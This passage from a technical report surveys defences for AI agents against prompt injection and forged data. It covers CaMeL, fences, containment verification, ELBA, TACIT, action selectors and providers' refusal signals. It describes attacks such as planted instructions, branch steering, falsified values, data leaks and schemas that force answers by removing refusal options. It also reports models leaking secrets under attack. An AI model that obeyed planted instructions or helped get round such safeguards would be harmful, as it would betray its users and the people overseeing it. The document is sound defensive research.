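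In a smaller test, removing either the named source or the urgent wording from one of these reports lowered its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. The agent had no tools, so it couldn't check the claim. A person given only the same text might do no better, but a human trader can usually look for a second report before acting.

More capable models helped only partly. On five of the strongest attacks, the success rate was 65% against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item in a block marked as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. Tests that label the false information can therefore make a model look much safer than it is. Newer models may be more sceptical, but scepticism alone can't establish whether a plausible report is true.

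### False values without unauthorized actions

Falsifying an output's content can be easier than breaking its format. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on AI-generated industrial documents, such as hazard classifications and quality inspections. Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. Attempts to falsify content succeeded most often in every task, at rates from 74% to 97%, while attempts to break the schema succeeded 61% to 71% of the time. Constrained decoding could prevent many of the broken schemas, but it would not stop the false content.

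Defences that control an agent's tools leave a similar gap. Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. With GPT-4o-mini, two of the tested defences, Progent and Melon, stopped nearly all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorized tool. They did little better than no defence when the attacker altered a parameter, supplied a false fact for an if-then decision or corrupted a calculation. In those cases the agent called a permitted tool for the wrong reason or with the wrong value. None of the tested defences separates the model that reads from the model that acts, so these results don't measure typed designs directly.

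Some agents that operate a computer through its screen use two models. A planner writes a program before any web page is loaded, and a quarantined model reads the screen while the program runs. The program therefore needs branches for what the page might contain, such as "if the displayed price is at most $50, buy the item". An attacker who makes the quarantined model falsely report a price of $50 or less can make the program buy the item without adding any action to the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering.

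*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) compared the two-model design with an ordinary agent on 74 attack cases, most of which involved manipulated values. The attack success rate was 89.5% for the two-model design and 94.4% for the ordinary agent. Separating the models prevents attackers from introducing new commands, but few of these attacks needed them.

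### What the value decides

Suppose a model wrongly marks a file "true" for being an invoice. If the agent only adds the file to a list for the accounting department, someone opens it, sees the mistake and deletes it. If a program pays every file marked "true", the same mistake might cost the company $8,000.

Repeated attempts also matter more for payments. Suppose a forged invoice has a 1% chance of passing, and an attacker sends 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

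$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A 1% error rate may be acceptable for the list, where it means about one unwanted file on average, but far too high for the payments, where it means the attacker will probably get paid. But the list is harmless only while someone reviews it. If another agent later pays everything on the list, the original boolean controls those payments too.

In the trading study, each false item moved about $16,000 of an agent's $20,000 in buying power. Wang and Saxena suggest capping how much a single decision can change the agent's position. With a $1,000 cap, the attacker could still turn "hold" into "buy", but would control one sixteenth as much money. The cap works even if nobody can tell which reports are false, but if the attacker can repeat the trick, a cap on total trading is also needed.

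### Combining several values

When several people supply values for the same question, software can combine them in a way that limits each person's influence, as the shopping agent does by taking the median of review scores. Suppose nine honest reviews would produce the scores 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, and an attacker replaces the highest scores with zeros.

| Scores the attacker controls | Resulting scores | Mean | Median |
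|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 3.1 | 0 |

One false score lowers the mean by more than a point but doesn't change the median, which is the fifth of the nine scores in order. If the attacker controls at most four scores, at least one honest score is at or below the median and at least one is at or above it, so the median stays within the range of the honest scores. An attacker who controls five scores can choose the median, which is then a worse summary than the mean.

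Jacob and colleagues assume that most reviews of a product are free of injections. They consider this realistic, and for a popular product it probably is. If a product has only three reviews, however, two false ones are enough to change the median score. They don't have to contain injections, because a dishonest one-star review has the same effect. The median protects against errors, lies and injections as long as they affect a minority of the scores. It offers no protection when there is only one source, such as a single invoice.

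Giving one model many documents doesn't limit the influence of any single document the way taking a median would. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 ordinary headlines to the trading agent's news, and a single false report still changed the decision every time on the three stocks they tested. The added headlines were general market news, though, so none of them contradicted the report.

### Checking ranges and sources

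A range check rejects impossible values, such as 400 years of work experience. It also limits how far one false value can move an average. If a review score could be any integer, one score of −1,000 would lower the mean in the example to about −104. With a range of 0 to 10, one false score can move the mean by at most 10/9, or about 1.1 points. But a range check can't detect twelve years of experience reported as two, and an attacker who knows the limits can choose a false value just inside them.

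A developer can set tighter limits when the user's request determines what is acceptable. Zingrillo and colleagues built COBRA, which attaches limits to each branch of the plan before the agent reads any web page. If a branch permits a price of $40, software blocks a request containing $80, whatever the quarantined model reported. In their benchmark, COBRA blocked all 199 attacks and kept 97% of the two-model agent's success on legitimate tasks.

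The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the resulting action breaks those limits, so the 0% doesn't cover false values within them. COBRA also can't check values that never appear in a request. Some online shops send only the item numbers at checkout and show the total on the screen. The quarantined model then has to read the total from the page, where it may confuse the shop's price with one in an advertisement.

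The best way to catch a false value is often to compare it with a record the attacker can't change. Before paying an invoice, a program can check the supplier, amount and bank details against a purchase order the company created earlier. This catches forged invoices as well as injections. It fails if the agent created the purchase order from an email by the same attacker, because both records then come from the attacker.

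Consulting more models doesn't provide this independence either. When Wang and Saxena had several agents debate the trade, the attack success rate was 74%. When analyst models reported to one trader instead, the rate was 9%, although the false story still appeared in the analysts' reports. The trader blocked many attacks, but it had no outside evidence that the story was false. Wang and Saxena recommend comparing separate news feeds, which would be a stronger test, but they did not try it.

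Models also differ in how well they use contradictory evidence they already have. In one test that gave models both real and fake market indicators, GPT-4o ignored the fake ones in every run, but GPT-5 changed its decision 60% of the time. In *TradeTrap* (2025), researchers replaced a trading agent's news with fabricated stories but kept giving it correct prices. Its total return fell to 5.26%, and its Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 4.34 to 3.20. Ordinary software should make any important comparison between records and block the action when they disagree.

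Software can also require the model to quote the passage that supports its answer, then check that the passage appears in the document. For the résumé with white text, an interviewer could then see that the quoted passage doesn't support twelve years of experience. The quotation should go to a person or an ordinary program, because passing it to the privileged model would reopen the free-text channel. This check helps with errors and injections, but it doesn't detect false statements in the document itself, since the model can quote those accurately.

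### Asking a person before costly actions

When no independent record exists, the system can ask someone to approve the action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, and that some commands are hard for non-experts to understand. Actions are also harder to review through a voice assistant than on a desktop screen, so it makes sense to reserve approval for costly or irreversible ones. A company that asks for approval only above $1,000 also needs a limit on total payments, because otherwise it could pay twenty false invoices for $900 each, or $18,000, without asking anyone to approve them.

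A person asked to approve an action needs more information than the model's answer. An employee who sees only "Invoice verified: true. Pay?" has no way to notice that the answer is false. Showing the bank account and the matching purchase order, taken directly from the company's records, gives the employee something to check.

If a task depends on a critical value that neither the user nor an authorized source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it before the agent visits any website. Nothing on a web page can trigger more questions later, so an attacker can't wear the user down with repeated requests or choose the wording of a question. This works for a spending limit or a recipient's account number, which the user can know in advance, but not for a price that the agent has to find online.

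## Fixed menus of actions and typed tool calls

No check catches every false value, so a developer may also want to limit which actions any value can trigger. The strictest limit is a short list of actions approved in advance. Looser designs let a model write a plan or a whole program, which ordinary software then checks.

### Choosing from a list

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the simplest design an action selector. The model translates a request in ordinary language into one of several predefined tool calls, and the software never returns the result to the model. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the settings page to change a password or payment details. No web page or file reaches the model, so a third party cannot insert instructions through one. A hostile customer can at most make the model choose the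 wrong action from the list. The email sorter is nearly an action selector, except that the message it translates comes from a stranger.

The drawback of a fixed menu is that developers have to anticipate every legitimate request. If an assistant for finding and moving files can run only fixed commands, developers spend most of their work writing those commands, and the user loses the flexible search that made a language model attractive. Another version compares each message with a list of approved requests and acts only if the message is similar enough to one of them, so it refuses reasonable requests that nobody thought of.

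### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

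The list prevents the AI from prescribing an opioid or isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It can't ensure that the AI picks the right cream, or that the patient's rash is acne at all. The physicians have to catch those mistakes, and they can do so before the patient gets the treatment only in the first stage. Looser review is easier to defend here than it would be for a longer menu, because a wrong cream will usually do limited harm.

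The thresholds are fairly small samples for detecting rare errors. If the AI made a serious error for 3% of patients, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 would be

$$0.97^{100} \approx 5\%$$

By the same standard, 500 patients without a serious error would still be compatible with a rate of 0.6%.

A legal agreement also limits the menu. The company's agreement with Utah, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), runs for twelve months and covers only the services in the company's written proposal. Any change to that proposal needs written approval signed by all parties, and adding a new kind of treatment would presumably count as a change. Most developers, by contrast, can extend a menu by editing a file. The company also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm caused by the AI's outputs.

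### Planning before reading

A fixed menu is too rigid for a general assistant. In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes a list of tool calls for each request, but it must finish the list before it reads anything untrusted. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails John Doe. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

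Some requests don't fit a fixed list of calls. "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation" requires an unknown number of emails to people the assistant still has to identify. The plan therefore has to leave gaps for later data, each of which an attacker could influence. A database agent that commits to its query in advance has a different problem, because it can't check whether the results answer the question.

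### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues took this approach further in 2025 with CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), in which the plan is a computer program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model that sees only the user's request writes the program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, a quarantined model supplies the answer and the interpreter stores it in a variable.

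Like FIDES, the interpreter tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags before every tool call. Short functions called policies allow or refuse the call.

Suppose a user asks CaMeL to email the notes of Tuesday's meeting to the client mentioned in them. The program fetches the notes, uses the quarantined model to extract the client's address, and sends the notes there. An attacker who can edit the notes has replaced the client's address with their own. Without tags, the interpreter would make exactly the planned calls and deliver the notes to the attacker. A policy that checks the tags can require the recipient's address to come from the user or the company's address book, so the interpreter would block the email. It would also block an email to the client's real address if that address appeared only in the notes.

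*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that writing these policies takes expertise in each application and that no method derives them automatically.

### What CaMeL's policies add

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* tested CaMeL, a two-model system, against forged-data attacks. Without CaMeL's policies, 25.0% of the attacks succeeded. Adding policies in normal mode lowered the rate only to 23.1%, while strict mode lowered it to zero.

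Strict mode also tags a value with the conditions that led to it. This addresses a leak that FIDES accepts, in which an agent's choices reveal private information. If a program sends "yes" after a positive medical test and "no" after a negative one, normal mode allows either word to be sent, while strict mode treats both as private.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure than several simpler defences on AgentDojo, the simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks described earlier. Those defences include removing tools the task doesn't need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after it. The paper describes the drop in completed tasks with CaMeL as comparatively modest.

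A more recent test found a much larger drop in task completion. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four current models. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks without policies and only 4 to 6 with them. Losing about two thirds of the completed tasks is a lot, even though Slack is a hard case for any design that plans in advance, because the right action often depends on what a message says.

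In the same test, all four models resisted all 105 combinations of task and planted instruction even without policies. AgentDojo's standard attacks therefore no longer show whether policies help, and evidence that they do would have to come from stronger attacks.

Two later projects extend CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to groups of agents. An instruction planted in a database can reach the agent that queries the database and then the agent that receives its report, and CaMeL treats the text as untrusted data at both points. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. This lets software check the whole plan against such rules before running it, whereas CaMeL checks each tool call just before the program makes it.

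### Removing tools at the first untrusted read

CaMeL's security rests on an argument about its design. Dongol's *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives a machine-checked proof about a simpler mechanism, called a fence. A fence is a rule by which the runtime monitor removes tools from an agent once the agent reads untrusted content.

In one of Dongol's examples, Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The agent has already looked up her account number, and it can fetch web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's site, with the account number in the address. If the model obeys, the request sends the number to the attacker. With a fence, the monitor revokes the fetching tool when the agent reads the email, and denies the request if the model attempts it. The agent can still summarize the email, since that doesn't require fetching web pages.

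Proving such an agent secure requires a definition that allows useful disclosure. An assistant that answers meeting requests is supposed to tell strangers when its user is free. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. Let Leaks(*X*) be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by giving agent *X* the same input in both cases and seeing different messages. In simplified form, an agent is relatively secure if

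$$\text{Leaks}(\text{agent}) \subseteq \text{Leaks}(\text{reference})$$

Suppose an injection makes the meeting assistant send its user's calendar. The assistant still passes, because the reference agent would have revealed the same calendar in response to a genuine meeting request. If the injection also makes the assistant send a password reset code, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent reveal that code.

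By the fence theorem, an agent is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. This holds for every plan and for any text the model mistakes for an instruction. In the proof, the monitor silently denies each injected call, so the call changes nothing the attacker can see. The reference agent can wait while this happens, and both agents then continue from the same point in the plan.

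Where the restriction is placed matters. For example, the plan itself might contain a "lock" step that revokes the tool for sending messages, and the agent might start with private data in memory.

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injected message could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret and the data in memory |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read a secret | The data in memory |
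| Early | Lock, read the email, read a secret | Nothing |

If the tool is removed after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret, an injection in the email can still make the agent use the tool before the removal. The agent's memory may also hold data from an earlier session, which the injection could expose. Only removing the tool before the agent reads the email prevents this.

### The theorem's conditions and omissions

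The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call. If planted text can make the agent run a whole program, that program might overwrite a variable that the plan later sends, without making any forbidden call. The theorem also assumes that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a model whose obedience depends on a secret or on the monitor's responses. It further assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. For agents that run indefinitely, Dongol adds the condition that the model must eventually stop obeying injections.

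The software must also route every tool call and every untrusted read through the monitor, and keep refusals hidden from the attacker. The attacker must not be able to write to any source the system treats as trusted, so a calendar that accepts strangers' invitations can't count as trusted.

The theorem does not cover planner errors, harm that leaks no information (such as deleting files), or tools whose reply depends on the request (such as a search engine run by the attacker). It also excludes the many agents in use whose model chooses each call as it goes, because they have no plan for a reference agent to follow.

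Relative security can be too lenient. Suppose the reference agent accepts a guess from the attacker and answers whether it matches a secret number. For any two possible secrets, the answer to some guess would distinguish them, so relative security permits an injection that reveals the whole number. Dongol also defines a stricter version, in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secret. The fence also satisfies this version.

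A monitor that refuses every call passes either test, because it stops the agent from doing anything that could leak data. Neither test measures how many useful tasks a restriction prevents. If the monitor revokes the sending tool after an assistant reads an email, the assistant can't reply, but the reference agent can't either, so the comparison shows no difference. Developers have to measure completed tasks separately.

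An assistant that handles one email after another eventually needs the monitor to restore its tools. If the monitor does this while an old email is still in the model's context, that email can trigger a leak. Dongol proves that restoring the tools is safe if the model starts a fresh session containing nothing from earlier emails.

User approval is another way to allow a reply. If Alice's approval permits whatever message the agent sends next, an injected instruction can make the agent send her private data. She has to approve the exact text, and even then an attacker who can time the messages may learn something.

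Dongol also modelled tags like those in CaMeL's normal mode. In one example, the tags were secure only because the monitor refused every reply, including the honest one. In another, the plan sent "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer, which leaked private information even though both messages passed the tag check. Strict mode is meant to prevent this kind of leak, but Dongol leaves its analysis to future work.

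### Limits that hold for any model behaviour

The fence theorem restricts how the model can misbehave. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, remove that restriction by proving properties of the framework, the ordinary software that turns a model's output into actions. In their proof, the model is a procedure with no contents that may return any value of the type "action". Let *A* be the set of possible actions, *s<sub>i</sub>* the state of the system before step *i*, and *e<sub>i</sub>* the effect the framework produces. The framework has to satisfy

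$$\forall a_0, a_1, \ldots \in A,\ \forall i:\ \Pi(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1})$$

where Π is the safety policy. The framework can reject an action, which counts as a step with no effect.

The proof shows that a simple model of the framework obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions, and that every step of a detailed model corresponds to a step of the simple one. By induction, no run of the detailed model can break the policy. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies both claims and compiles the result to Python. A more capable or more hostile AI model doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof covers every action it could take.

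Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework in which the model can take four kinds of action. The policy lets the model read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. In tests of the compiled program, the framework rejected every action that violated the policy.

A proof is of little use if the policy it proves omits something important. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal specifications. In one variation of the experiment, the policy template had no field for the main effect of one workflow. The model detected the mismatch and left the closest field empty. A rule about every entry in an empty list is always true, so Dafny accepted the proof and the specification passed three further quality checks, but nothing monitored the effect.

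### Rejecting a program before it runs

Many tasks require computation as well as a choice among actions. An agent that writes programs can do both, but it is difficult to stop it from writing a harmful one. Zhou and colleagues address this with ELBA, which makes the agent write in Haskell, whose types record the side effects a program can have. If a developer asks for a plain integer, a program that deletes files before returning the integer has the wrong type. The compiler rejects it before any of it runs, and the agent has to try again.

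A developer can also define types for a particular policy. Zhou and colleagues built ELBA, an agent that compiles bibliographies using only entries from DBLP, a computer science database. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of type "Trusted", and only the function that downloads entries from DBLP can create such values. The agent can sort and filter entries but can't invent one. Over 100 tasks, 19 of the 1,002 citations from an ordinary agent contained invented details, compared with none of ELBA's 925.

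Zhou and colleagues prove that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call an agent. They argue that a call to an agent behaves like an ordinary function that obtains code, checks its type and runs it only if the check succeeds. The proof makes no assumption about the code the model writes.

ELBA controls private and untrusted data while the program runs, rather than beforehand, using an existing Haskell library that checks labels. The types only ensure that the agent's program can't bypass the library. This lets the agent read data and then decide what to do, within the limits the labels impose after the read. With no attacks and both systems enforcing policies, ELBA completed more of the 21 Slack tasks than CaMeL.

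| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

The exact size of the lead is uncertain because there were so few tasks. The two systems also didn't enforce identical policies. ELBA took about three times as long because it calls the model again whenever it needs to respond to new data.

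Since the standard attacks all failed, Zhou and colleagues simulated a worst case. Whenever part of the agent read a planted instruction, they replaced its task with the attacker's text. Without policies, 16% to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded, after the researchers discounted 29 runs in which the benchmark had counted a harmless visit to a fixed web address as a success. The agent completed 40% to 48% of its tasks under these attacks with policies, compared with 67% to 76% without them. This is better evidence for the policies than the standard test, because the result doesn't depend on the model resisting the planted instructions.

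TACIT, the system presented in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), does more of the checking before the program runs. It uses an experimental Scala 3 feature that records in a function's type which files, network connections and other resources the function can use. TACIT keeps secret data in a container called "Classified", and the agent can process the contents only with functions that use no such resources. For example, a function that converts a secret to capital letters passes the check, but one that also writes it to a file doesn't.

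If a task requires reading a secret document, the agent can send the container holding it to a separate trusted model, which returns its answer in another container. The user can read that answer on a private screen, while the agent sees only asterisks. Odersky and colleagues argue that this avoids a weakness in CaMeL, whose tags disappear once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text.

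TACIT was tested on a software project with a folder of passwords and other secrets. Each of two models faced 120 combinations of a task and a planted instruction, and 11 direct or deceptive requests for the secrets. With the container, whose rule the compiler enforces, neither model revealed a secret in any of its 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11, including 8 of the 11 direct or deceptive requests.

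### What each approach has to trust

All these methods shift trust away from the model that handles untrusted content, but each relies on other components.

| Approach | Must work correctly | Doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The planning model, the interpreter, the tags and the handwritten policies | False values that the policies allow |
| Fence | The planner, the monitor and the division of sources into trusted and untrusted | Harm without a leak, and leaks through timing |
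| Containment verification | The policy, Dafny, the small program that passes on the model's actions, and the assumption that every effect goes through the framework | False or manipulative text, and effects that bypass the framework |
| ELBA | The Haskell compiler and the libraries that define the policy | Bad choices among permitted operations |
| TACIT | The Scala compiler, the resource library, the software that runs the program, and the separate model that reads secrets | Wrong answers, leaks through timing, and harm by outside programs that the agent may start |

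Most of these components are ordinary software, which people can inspect and test more thoroughly than a model. The policies are probably the weakest part, since even a correct compiler will enforce a rule that omits something important.

### A menu item with a free-text argument

"Send an email" may be one item on a short menu, but the body of the email can contain any text, and 300 tokens can carry up to about 5,100 bits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how an injection could use the body to hide private data in invisible characters or to ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action.

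A shell is the extreme case because its single argument, a text command, can express almost anything the computer can do. Developers often try to control it by comparing each command with a list of forbidden patterns. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checked only the first of several joined commands against its list. Pattern matching also misses a command that uses Python to open a forbidden file. Moon and Varshney say that, in containment verification, including a shell in the interface reduces the guarantee to whatever the shell itself ensures.

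The best remedy is to remove the free text. A booking agent can insert a time slot into a fixed message, and a database agent can fill values into a query that a developer wrote. ELBA does something similar for files. A program receives a value that stands for one folder instead of a written path. The program can narrow that value to a file inside the folder but can't widen it.

If a task needs free text, software can still control where the text comes from and who receives it. ELBA's direct-message tool, for example, checks a message's label against the recipient before sending it. That check would still allow the message to the coworker if the coworker is permitted to read everything in it. Catching that message requires someone to read it before it is sent.

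Even a narrowly restricted argument can leak a little information. In another of Dongol's examples, the agent may fetch only one approved web address. An attacker injects an instruction to fetch that address if a secret bit is 0 and a forbidden one if the bit is 1. The monitor blocks the forbidden request, so the attacker learns the bit if they can see whether a request went out.

### Harmless actions in a harmful order

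A menu can be unsafe even if each item on it has been approved separately. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that has committed to two ordinary commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. Similarly, Dongol proves that Alice's email agent is secure with either the inbox or the fetching tool alone, but leaks with both.

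Ten actions can form 100,000 different sequences of five, too many to review by hand, so the software has to keep track of what has already happened. A fence records only whether the agent has read untrusted content. CaMeL's tags record the source of every value. The policy in containment verification can refer to the system's state, so a developer could forbid network requests after the agent has read payroll data. The PocketFlow policy has no rule of this kind. It checks each file and each tool separately, and tracks only the number of steps from one step to the next.

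Limiting how often an agent can use a tool helps only if the agent reaches the limit before it reads untrusted content. Dongol describes an agent that may send one message. If it reads an untrusted email first, an injection in the email can make it use that message to reveal a secret, and the monitor then blocks the message it had planned to send. If the agent sends its planned message before reading the email, the injection can't make it send another.

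Under TACIT's rule, a secret stays in its container however many steps the agent takes and in whatever order, so a developer doesn't have to predict the harmful sequence. This works for leaks because every leak requires the secret to reach someone. Other harmful combinations have no such common feature. For example, two acne creams that are each safe alone can irritate the skin when a patient uses both, so software that prevents this needs a specific rule about those creams and a record of what the patient already has.

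## Misuse by the person making the request

A fixed set of outputs also restricts the person making the request. That person may want something harmful and, unlike the sender of a planted email, can read every answer and try again. The protection this gives depends on who wrote the restriction. If a furniture shop's chatbot can return only a few links, the shop has decided in advance what any customer can get from it. On a commercial model service, the customer sends the schema with the prompt, so a hostile customer also sets the limits on the answer.

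### A support bot with a few links

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions about products and can file returns or cancel orders. Suppose the shop turns it into an action selector with eight links. The model outputs a number from 1 to 8, and ordinary software displays the matching page. A customer who asks how to build a bomb would see one of those eight pages. Rewording the request wouldn't produce the instructions, because the shop's staff wrote every page the bot can show. OpenAI similarly advises developers to send a customer to the best-matching support article instead of having the model write a new answer.

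Fixed links also prevent what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a screenshot attack, in which a user gets the bot to write something off-topic or insulting and then publishes it. A looser defence uses a second model to classify each message as about furniture or not. But it classifies the message as a whole, so a customer can get an unrelated request past it by adding the request to a real question about sofas.

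Restricting the model to a small set of answers doesn't protect other customers' data. In another example from the same source, a user books a table and asks whether a friend called John has any bookings that week, supposedly to plan a surprise party. Even a true-or-false answer would reveal whether he does. The software should therefore identify the user from the login and give the model access only to that user's records.

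### Removing the customer's text before the reply

Many shops will want the bot to write a reply, which reopens a free-text channel to the customer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose context minimization, which means deleting text from the model's input once the model no longer needs it. In their example, a customer asks for a quote on a new car and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The system handles the message in four steps:

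1. The model turns the message into a database query for the latest offers.
2. Software runs the query.
3. Software deletes the customer's message from the model's context.
4. The model writes a reply from the query and its result.

If the message were still there in step 4, the instruction could change the price in the reply, no matter how tightly the developer had restricted the query. Deleting the message also protects honest customers who paste in a prompt from an attacker's website. Otherwise, that prompt might make the bot put their data into a malicious link.

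The query stays in the context, so it shouldn't have a free-text field such as "notes", where the customer's instruction could remain. With only typed fields, the customer can choose which car the reply describes but can't dictate what it says about the price.

The model that writes the reply also receives less information about what the customer wanted. Someone who asks whether a sofa will fit through an 80-centimetre door may get only the sofa's dimensions, unless the query has a field for the door's width. A follow-up such as "and in blue?" fails unless the software has stored the product separately.

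### Many small answers, and short harmful ones

A patient user can still combine many small answers. At 50 requests a day, one account would need 202 days to collect the roughly 10,100 email labels that can together carry a page of text, but 100 accounts would need only about two. The protection a request limit gives therefore depends on the checks on opening an account. OpenAI suggests requiring a login and, for more security, a credit card or identity card. Developers can also attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code that traces activity to one end user, but OpenAI doesn't require this for every product.

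Reviewing answers one at a time won't reveal this kind of extraction, because each answer looks ordinary. The requests are more informative. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organization that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets errors and a warning email. It loses access if the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days. This would catch a slow extraction better than a fast one spread over many accounts.

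As with short secrets, limiting output bits helps little when the harmful answer is short. A stalker needs only a street address, and someone choosing between two plans for an attack needs only one bit. A general assistant that can reply only "true" or "false" is still dangerous because the user can ask it any yes/no question. The furniture bot is safer mainly because the developer has also fixed the question, so it always answers which page best fits the message.

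Other harmful outputs are naturally structured. Google's *Structured output*, a guide for developers using its Gemini models, has an example schema for recipes, with text fields for ingredients, quantities and instructions. The example is a recipe for chocolate chip cookies, but instructions for making a poison would fit the same schema. A cooking app could restrict the ingredient field to a list of approved foods, though it would lose some unusual recipes. A coding assistant has no such easy fix, because a grammar for a programming language allows malware along with every other program.

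### When the requester writes the schema

A provider has as much reason to distrust the schema as it does to distrust the prompt. Most customers who send schemas are developers with ordinary purposes, but some may be hostile, and an honest developer may pass on schemas from an app's users. A schema also contains text, and OpenAI allows up to 120,000 characters (roughly 20,000 words) of field names, definition names and fixed values. Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the expected format to the model.

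A schema with no place for a refusal can force an answer. Suppose a schema permits only "yes" and "no", and without that constraint the model would refuse 98% of the time, answer "yes" 1.5% of the time and "no" 0.5%. If decoding masks the refusal, the model replies "yes" 75% of the time, and training it to refuse more often would still leave it no way to refuse. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *When Choices Become Risks* and found that constraints written by the requester can weaken refusals.

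### How providers handle refusals

The major providers avoid the forced answer by letting a refusal or a safety block override the schema. When OpenAI launched structured outputs in 2024, it included a separate field that tells the developer's program when the model has refused. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers that can decline a request before the model starts its answer or partway through it. Google Cloud lists a possible violation of safety policies and prohibited content among the reasons its models may stop.

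| Provider | Signal to the developer's program | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "refusal" field, or "content_filter" as the reason for stopping | The refusal may not follow the schema, and a filtered answer may be incomplete |
| Anthropic | "refusal" as the reason for stopping | The answer may be empty, incomplete or outside the schema |
| Google | A reason for stopping such as "SAFETY" or "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" | A streamed answer has empty content if a filter blocks it |

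The program has to check these signals before it uses the answer. Anthropic's API returns a refusal with the standard HTTP success code, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. Anthropic also tells developers to discard any partial output.

Developers can have Anthropic's service retry a declined request on another model. By default, Anthropic chooses the fallback model based on the type of risk, and for some types it lets the refusal stand. If a developer writes a retry program that ignores the type of risk, it could keep trying to get a harmful answer after the first refusal.

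These signals don't cover harmless requests that don't fit the schema. OpenAI warns that its models always try to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. It suggests telling the model to return empty values or a fixed sentence in such cases.

The providers are less explicit about whether they screen schemas for harmful content. The clearest sign is Anthropic's warning that a field for the model's reasoning, in JSON output or a tool's input, can lead to a refusal, as can similar wording in a tool's description. This suggests that some of Anthropic's checks respond to what a schema contains, although this rule concerns copying the model's internal reasoning.

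Anthropic tells customers not to put patients' health information in schemas. It stores compiled schemas separately from messages, for up to 24 hours after their last use, and doesn't give them the same privacy protections. A safety filter built for messages could similarly miss schemas. Providers may screen schemas more thoroughly than they announce, since describing the checks in detail would help people get around them.

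### Refusal options

A developer can include options in the schema for when the model shouldn't choose any of the regular answers. The furniture bot could have a ninth option, "none of these", that leads to the contact page, and a tenth for refusing. Going from eight outputs to ten raises the bot's output capacity only from 3 bits to 3.3. Chen and colleagues also recommend an option that sends the case to a person.

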